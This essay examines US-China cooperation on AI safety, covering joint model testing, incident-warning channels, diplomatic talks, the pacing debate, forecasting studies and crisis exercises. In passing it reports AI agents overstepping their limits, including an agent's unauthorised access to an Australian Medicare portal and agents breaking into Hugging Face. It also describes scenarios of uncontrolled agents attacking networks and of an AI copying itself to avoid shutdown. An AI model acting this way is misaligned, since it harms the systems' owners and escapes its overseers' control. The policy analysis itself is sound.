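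Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent someone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The circumstances favoured sharing because an accidental Soviet explosion could have led to a war that harmed both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods may be harder to separate from the systems they protect.

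### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to look for safety research that competitors could support together. They included Americans and Chinese, and came from universities, public institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides this research into assessing risks, building AI systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling those systems after release.

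A planning committee wrote the first draft of the new report, building on the International AI Safety Report, and the participants commented on the draft. The committee's members included Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They looked for areas of mutual interest, where sharing results would help everyone and put a competitor at little disadvantage. Aircraft makers similarly compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash is bad for all of them. The areas proposed in the new report include methods for verification and for measuring risk.

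This is close to Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion, but it isn't independent support, because Bengio and others worked on both. The participants also relied on their own judgement of what would be safe to share, and could not commit their governments to pay for anything or let researchers work together.

Progress since then seems modest. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, lists the Consensus among several efforts that have mostly proceeded separately. She hoped that the Geneva dialogue would connect them and that the testing institutes would work with the UN panel. NAAIMES's guidance helps with the first part of the agenda, assessing risks, but the network based it on its own members' work, so it can't be counted as a result of the Consensus.

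### Leaks and benefits so far

The clearest benefit of cooperation so far is better testing. The institutes corrected a false difference of more than 6 points, found unsafe answers that their AI judge had missed, and discovered faults that made agents look less capable than they were. It is less clear whether any of this made a model safer. Vij and colleagues offer lessons for developers, but they don't reveal which model got which results, so outsiders can't check whether either of the two improved.

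Bucknall and colleagues give no example of a country gaining an advantage over a rival through joint AI safety research. Their two examples, human feedback and step-by-step reasoning, show that safety and testing methods can also make AI more capable. But researchers published both methods openly, so neither example involves a secret leaking to a partner.

Ordinary AI research offers some indirect evidence. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. The laboratory's first head later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. The United States and China both clearly benefited, though nobody can say which gained more. American and Chinese researchers still write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been American researchers'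 most frequent foreign partner on AI safety.

The lack of known leaks from joint testing is only slightly reassuring. The network doesn't include China, and most of the models it tested were already free to download, so there was little to steal. A rival that learned something valuable would have no reason to announce it. The United States and China could find out more by starting with work where a leak would do little damage, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident.

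## Incident channels and government talks

Once two governments agree on what counts as an AI incident, they can promise to warn each other when one happens. An incident channel is a standing line of communication for these warnings. It requires much less than an arms treaty, since neither government has to give up anything it is building. But it deals with dangers that have already appeared, so it helps governments identify joint risks rather late. A prompt warning could still stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and could alert the other country to a kind of failure its own companies are about to run into.

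### From a company's alarm to a foreign capital

Suppose an AI agent run by a company in country A breaks into a hospital's computers in country B. A warning has to pass through six steps:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. It reports the incident to its own government.
3. That government decides whether the incident is serious enough to tell B.
4. A technical contact in A reaches a counterpart in B.
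5. The two contacts exchange what B needs to protect itself and hold back other secrets.
6. B shuts the agent out, and its leaders decide how to respond.

The second step needs a law or at least a firm rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group, announced by the US government in July 2026, in which AI developers and essential services share software flaws that advanced AI has found. Sharing flaws is different from a duty to report that an agent has escaped control. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and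 catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count.

Experts also disagree about where the threshold in the third step will probably be. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A would warn B as soon as it knew the agent was inside the hospital's network if they used Triolo's trigger, but might wait until the hospital had stopped working if they used Chan's.

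A low threshold for sending notices brings earlier warnings but also many more of them. If 100 break-ins a year led to 100 notices, and only two of the break-ins were dangerous, technical staff could review every notice, but presidents would not have time to. The governments could therefore set a low threshold for notifying technical staff and a higher one for notifying leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

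Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first notice could be short. B needs to know when the agent got in, which machines it used and whether it is still active, but not how the company trained the model.

B also has to believe the notice, and an attacker could claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose B at first considers the two equally likely. If A would always send a notice after an accident, and would send a false one after half of its attacks, a notice lowers the chance that it was an attack only to one in three. If the notice had to list every machine the agent had entered, so that B could shut it out, few attackers would want to send one. If they sent one after only 10% of attacks, a notice would lower the chance to about 9%. Technical detail can therefore reassure a rival more than a leader's promise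 can.

Incident channels don't help if the other government doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined the US defence secretary's request for a call.

### 84 days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) lists the case among several recent examples of AI acting without human oversight.

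August ran from day 44 to day 74, so detection took between 44 and 74 days. The news then took another 10 to 40 days to reach the government. The table shows how long the whole process would have taken with faster steps.

| Change | Days from access to the government knowing |
|---|---|
| What happened | 84 |
| OpenAI discovers the access within a day, with the same delay afterwards | 11 to 41 |
| The government hears within a day of discovery | 45 to 75 |
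| Both | 2 |

Faster detection would have shortened the delay most. Governments talk about this step least because it takes place inside a company. A regulator could require developers to record every outside system their agents contact and to review the records daily. Better alarms at the portal might have achieved the same.

A reporting deadline would have saved less time but would be easier to introduce. Companies may object that they need time to confirm what happened, and a hasty report can be wrong. They could send a short first notice and correct it later.

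A channel between Washington and Canberra would probably have made little difference, since a company can contact a friendly government directly. If the portal had been Chinese, OpenAI might well have wanted to go through the US government first, and the third and fourth steps would have mattered much more. An alarm in June, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, might also have made the company more careful, although other warnings did not prevent that break-in.

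### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The idea of an emergency line between the United States and China dates to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about wanting one. The two governments agreed to hold formal talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

*Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in China Daily, reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

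The meeting was also a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because technical experts led the American team while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, similar to earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

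Better staffing alone might not have made the talks succeed. If Chinese officials doubted that AI could escape control, they would have seen little danger to avert, and restrictions would mainly have helped the country that was ahead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally" regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Like Sullivan's view, most accounts of what went wrong come from the American side, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

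In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. If an AI system analysed radar signals and a president then decided whether to launch, that would be consistent with the narrower promise but not the broader one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* uses the narrower wording, and neither version includes a way to check compliance.

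The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Sullivan says he urged Trump's team to keep up the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

### From Mythos to the September agreement

Their interest grew in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

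The two governments worried about somewhat different dangers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who later led the talks for Washington, said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worried the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. Singer thought both governments still wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. An incident channel meets that need without requiring them to settle whose fear is more justified.

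Expectations for the talks were low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Triolo predicted that the two sides might use the first meeting to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. This avoided the subject that had taken over the Geneva talks.

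Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
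|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Undefined | Undefined |
| Deadline for a warning | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a government could try to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary agent by arguing that the agent was not super intelligent.

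The leaders agreed to create an incident channel but left nearly all of its design for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The two texts do not name the officials who would answer, and they do not require companies to report anything. On 3 October, a week after the summit, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

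The Chinese text also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A crisis line could matter a great deal if an AI agent entered a military network, but only if the technical and military contacts could reach each other quickly.

### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan so far in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence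 Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how the alerts would work.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chip restrictions, which had derailed the Geneva talks, were therefore in dispute again when Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November.

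The leaders met the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they announced no major breakthrough, and the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

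After returning home, Bessent described a more specific result in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This covers far more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves an AI system's plan in ten seconds is still involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

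Talks on AI continued despite the new chip rules, which is mildly encouraging. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, the next useful achievement would be something routine, such as a list of contacts or a form for the first notice of an incident.

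Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries use to discuss encounters at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. However, China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and so gave up a means of managing accidents when tension was high. The meetings resumed only in 2024.

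### How governments report nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments have already had to write down triggers and deadlines for other dangers that cross borders. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear power plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

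The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, are more exact. They require a government to report an event to WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

- Could the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

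Governments must always report smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident whose radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state | Two of the four questions, or one of the listed diseases |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Who must hear | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, directly or through it | WHO |
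| Standing contact | Available at all times | Available at all times |
| Information from others | Other states can detect radiation | WHO can ask about outside reports and expects a first reply within 24 hours |

The nuclear convention leaves more to the judgement of the state where the accident happens. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from the southern Urals in Russia, but the Russian government denied any accident there and sent no notification. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to be harmful, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply. A state could make the same argument about the word "serious" in an AI agreement.

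The health regulations have worked well at times. In April 2009, the United States reported a new swine flu virus to WHO one day after a laboratory had identified the second case. The regulations worked less well at the start of Covid-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. They asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. The precise deadline didn't ensure that the most important information arrived quickly.

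Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa.

A government that discovers an accident may weigh the harm of admitting it against the risk of being found out. Suppose the government loses 4 units, in embarrassment and lost trade, if it admits the accident, and 20 if it stays silent and others find out. Silence then has the smaller expected loss if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If a confidential channel reduced the loss from admitting the accident to 1 unit, the chance of discovery would have to be below 5% for silence to be the better choice.

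A government that hides a radiation leak is likely to be caught, because radiation is fairly easy to detect from abroad. An AI incident may be easier to hide, because an agent can cross a border without leaving a clear sign of who owns it. An AI channel therefore needs to limit the consequences of admitting an incident. The two governments could promise to keep prompt notices confidential and not to use them as grounds for sanctions. They could also follow the health regulations in keeping a short list of incidents that they must always report, such as any uncontrolled agent inside a hospital, power grid or military network. Such a list would leave less room for argument than a general threshold.

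### What unofficial dialogues add

Scientists and former officials can discuss a danger in unofficial dialogues before their governments are ready to. They cannot commit their governments to anything, so they can admit doubts or try out wording without making a concession.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a good example. Their first meeting, in England in October 2023, brought together Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other leading Chinese and Western researchers. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they called for limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. At talks in Geneva two months later, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical risk, according to the American account. Anyone who had heard only from these officials might have concluded that nobody in China took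 the danger seriously.

Such a statement may also have little influence at first. The scientists had agreed on a danger, but the Geneva talks still failed.

In September 2024, the group met in Venice and called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, including the reporting of incidents. At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them. Two years after the Venice meeting, the American and Chinese governments agreed to create their channel. Mythos and a series of accidents had by then given both governments their own reasons to want one, so the agreement can't be credited to the Venice meeting, though its proposal was already available to them.

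People who join such dialogues usually already believe in cooperation, so their agreement says little about what generals or trade officials would accept.

Other groups include people with more commercial concerns. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published the conclusions of an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy. Participants recognised that AI creates systemic risks that no country can deal with alone, but they also discussed tariffs, rare earths and market access. Such a group can identify which trade concessions might make cooperation on AI acceptable, though AI may receive too little attention alongside the other subjects.

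Chinese scholars have lately favoured narrow projects. One, quoted by AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on safety tests, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her proposal is close to what Bessent said he wanted in November, so experts and officials in the two countries now share at least one fear.

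### The dispute over pacing

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of more dangerous AI systems, which a warning after an accident does not do. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate globally. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading American laboratories also called for "pacing the frontier", ThePrint reported. The argument for pacing is that developers and governments need time to learn how to control each generation of systems before they build the next, and that no company can easily take that time while its rivals rush ahead.

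According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Amodei thought regulation would require cooperation with China, but he also thought the United States should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. That second view makes his proposal easier to defend in Washington, though the Chinese government is less likely to accept it.

Both governments at first rejected the idea, each claiming it would help the other country. Trump dismissed fears about human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to preserve the US advantage.

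The two objections make more sense if they refer to different kinds of slowdown. Suppose the United States leads by nine months of work at full speed. Trump's fear fits a slowdown by American companies alone. If they work at half speed for a year, they do six months' worth of work while their Chinese rivals do twelve, and the lead shrinks to three months. China's fear is closer to what happens if both countries slow to half speed. The lead stays at nine months' worth of work, but China now needs 18 months to reach the point where the United States stands today. An agreement that suited both would have to offer China something in return, perhaps access to chips or to the benefits of American models.

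The example assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at full speed on their own. In spring 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on such copying, a pause in the United States would also slow China, and Trump's objection would be weaker.

By the September summit, the tone had softened, but American policy hadn't changed much. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Afterwards his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China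 Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's words don't amount to an offer to slow down either, because a government can support human control in general and still build as fast as it can.

Some Americans are sceptical of any deal with China. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, urges the United States to approach such talks with its own interests in mind. China has often obtained better terms in negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party. Many in Washington now think that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an agreement on cybersecurity under President Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, others suspect that China's stated focus on practical uses of AI hides a programme to match human intelligence. Most insiders, however, believe that Beijing's guidance to Chinese companies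 reflects its real priorities.

In May, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A lead may well make the United States more willing to talk, because it expects to write the rules. But, as Sullivan observed, that lead also makes China more likely to see the rules as a trap.

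These objections are strongest against limits on development, because China could gain a lead by secretly breaking a limit, and the methods for detecting violations are still immature. An incident channel carries much less risk for the United States. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than without a channel, unless it had relied on the warnings and relaxed its own defences. A false notice could do more harm than a missing one, which is another reason to demand technical details.

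## Forecasts, crisis exercises and AI advisers

A single government, company or university can ask forecasters how likely a danger is, get officials to rehearse a crisis, or use AI to look for terms that both sides of a dispute would accept. Testing networks and incident channels, by contrast, work only once governments have agreed to set them up.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Record |
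|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | A precise question with a deadline | Forecasters give probabilities and revise them as news arrives | A probability | Dated forecasts that someone can score later |
| Crisis exercises | An invented crisis and experienced players | Players take roles and decide what to do, turn by turn | Decisions, disputes and missing procedures | Notes on what players did and what they lacked |
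| AI advisers | Each side's views or acceptable terms | AI drafts or searches for something both sides accept | A proposed text or deal | Drafts and reactions, or only the final match if the terms are secret |

### Making a question precise

A forecasting question needs a specific event, a deadline and a judge. Without these, as in "Will AI get out of control soon?", two people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. A more usable question is whether METR will report by the end of 2030 that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. This question would still have to specify what counts as copying, because copying a file to a rented server is much easier than breaking into a guarded data centre.

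Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who says 30% scores 0.7², or 0.49, if the event happens and 0.3², or 0.09, if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25 and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30, because the expected score is lowest when she reports the probability she believes.

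Scoring past forecasts is a poor way to judge who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Nobody can usefully score a forecast of human extinction. Forecasters therefore look for earlier events that would change people's minds about how likely such a disaster is.

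### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for such events. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predictions. The worried participants were experts in the field. The two groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

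| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

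Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap. Many participants who changed their forecasts gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The groups had similar expectations about how capable AI would become, but differed much more about how fast that would change the world. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

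Events before 2030 looked unlikely to settle the matter. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions it found to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

An invented example shows why the figure can be so small. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The expert sees a 50% chance that METR will find the dangerous ability described above. Her estimate would rise to 26% if it did and fall to 14% if it didn't. The sceptic sees a 10% chance, and his estimate would rise to 5.5% or fall to 0.5%. If METR doesn't find the ability, the gap between them shrinks from 19 points to 13.5. If it does, the gap grows to 20.5 points, even though the sceptic's estimate is more than five times what it was. For a government deciding on precautions, that increase could matter more than the remaining gap.

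The sceptics in the study were generally not persuaded by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their forecasts. If-then commitments are therefore a possible compromise between the two groups. The break-in at Hugging Face was only a partial demonstration because OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

With 22 participants, the study is weak evidence about experts in general. The worried participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. One reader of the summary argued that a long argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is probably not good enough. Another pointed out that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument than expecting history to continue. Both points seem fair, but they don't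 settle who is right about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute published its data in *adversarial-collab*, including how each participant, under an alias, expected each answer to change their forecast. Most of the questions resolve by 2030, so anyone will be able to check who was better at predicting the near term, though it will be harder to say how much that reveals about 2100.

Some researchers doubt that forecasts should give a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides don't, but you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6. Two governments might agree on such a range even if they could never agree on one number. But wide ranges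 are hard to score, because a forecaster could always answer "between 0 and 100%" and never be wrong.

### Forecasts as early warnings

Experts can be badly wrong about their own field. Dafoe recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. Two years later the brothers built an aeroplane. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

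Uncertainty in forecasts affects when a government should start to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the government waits until the median forecast puts a dangerous ability 18 months away. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasters, the safeguard would be late half the time, and more often if forecasters underestimate progress. The government would do better to start 18 months before the date by which forecasters see a 10% chance of the ability. It would then usually finish early, which is worthwhile if the safeguard costs little compared with the harm.

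The 2026 finding suggests that forecasts of AI abilities go out of date quickly and that governments should ask for new ones every few months. The finding is about progress on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that experts have underestimated the danger.

### Intelligence Rising

Officials can rehearse a crisis to learn whether their government would know what to do in one, which they can't learn from forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build very powerful AI, between September 2020 and July 2024. They review the games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

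1. The players, usually 8 to 12 of them, form four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.
2. In each turn, every team picks up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pay for. The teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret.
3. A facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its political, military and cyber power.
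4. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a roll of the dice usually decides whether the system is safe.

In game after game, teams stole each other's AI secrets and companies sided with their own governments. The companies told everyone that safety was vital but often neglected it in their own research. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader. Rivals often tried to negotiate at the last moment, but they usually ran out of time before they could agree on terms.

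Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and usually at least one team then cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players worked on AI risks or were training to.

In one less obvious result, building up armies seemed to do less harm to stability than building up cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because rivals can see an army growing, but teams can build cyber power in secret. If so, this supports the case for making AI projects visible to inspectors.

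However, the rules produced some of these results. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually fell behind. Players also knew the game was about to end and that some endings counted as winning, which gave them a reason to gamble that real leaders don't have. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in a written record after only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases.

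### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises for people closer to government. Players spend two hours acting as the US president's national security team. They respond to an AI crisis, then respond again after it has developed further, usually for the worse. The exercises cover artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the crises on the way to it. RAND loosely describes AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

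*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a different crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, ten runs with 119 participants.

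| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months, then a US company claims to have built it | A quick way to check such claims and to judge whether being first brings a lasting lead |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible | Faster identification of attackers, targeted shutdowns and a back channel to China |
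| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race for similar weapons | Better biological surveillance and early warning |

The Robot Insurgency exercise has the most to do with joint risks. In the first turn, players did not know who was behind the cyberattack. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If the attacker was an AI system that nobody controlled, they wanted China's help to shut down networks before the system spread. They could hardly do both at once, so their response depended on finding the culprit quickly. OpenAI took a week to find the culprit after the Hugging Face break-in.

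Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that attackers might have taken over. But they didn't know which machines the government could shut down without shutting down everything, or which power and water systems to disconnect first. In one run, they realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the networks players would need to call their allies. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to China that the two governments had set up and practised using before the crisis. The planned incident channel could meet this need once someone designs it.

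Players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how the United States should deal with China over AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, even at some risk to stability. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. As in the race models, the advice depended on how much the players thought a lead was worth.

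CIGI, a Canadian research institute, also held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Its report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments immediately start planning for the most difficult scenarios. RAND's Girven similarly calls preparedness a discipline that people must practise before they need it.

### Why a game cannot give a probability

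A single run of a crisis game can reveal a missing procedure, even if the crisis is unlikely. If eleven experienced officials need to call Beijing and none of them knows whom to call, there is a gap. Someone still has to check whether a procedure exists that the players didn't know about. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, who might not know which procedures the government has in place.

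The exercise's designers decided that AI agents would attack, so the attack happened in every run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations, but running thousands more would not help us estimate how often such attacks will happen in the real world.

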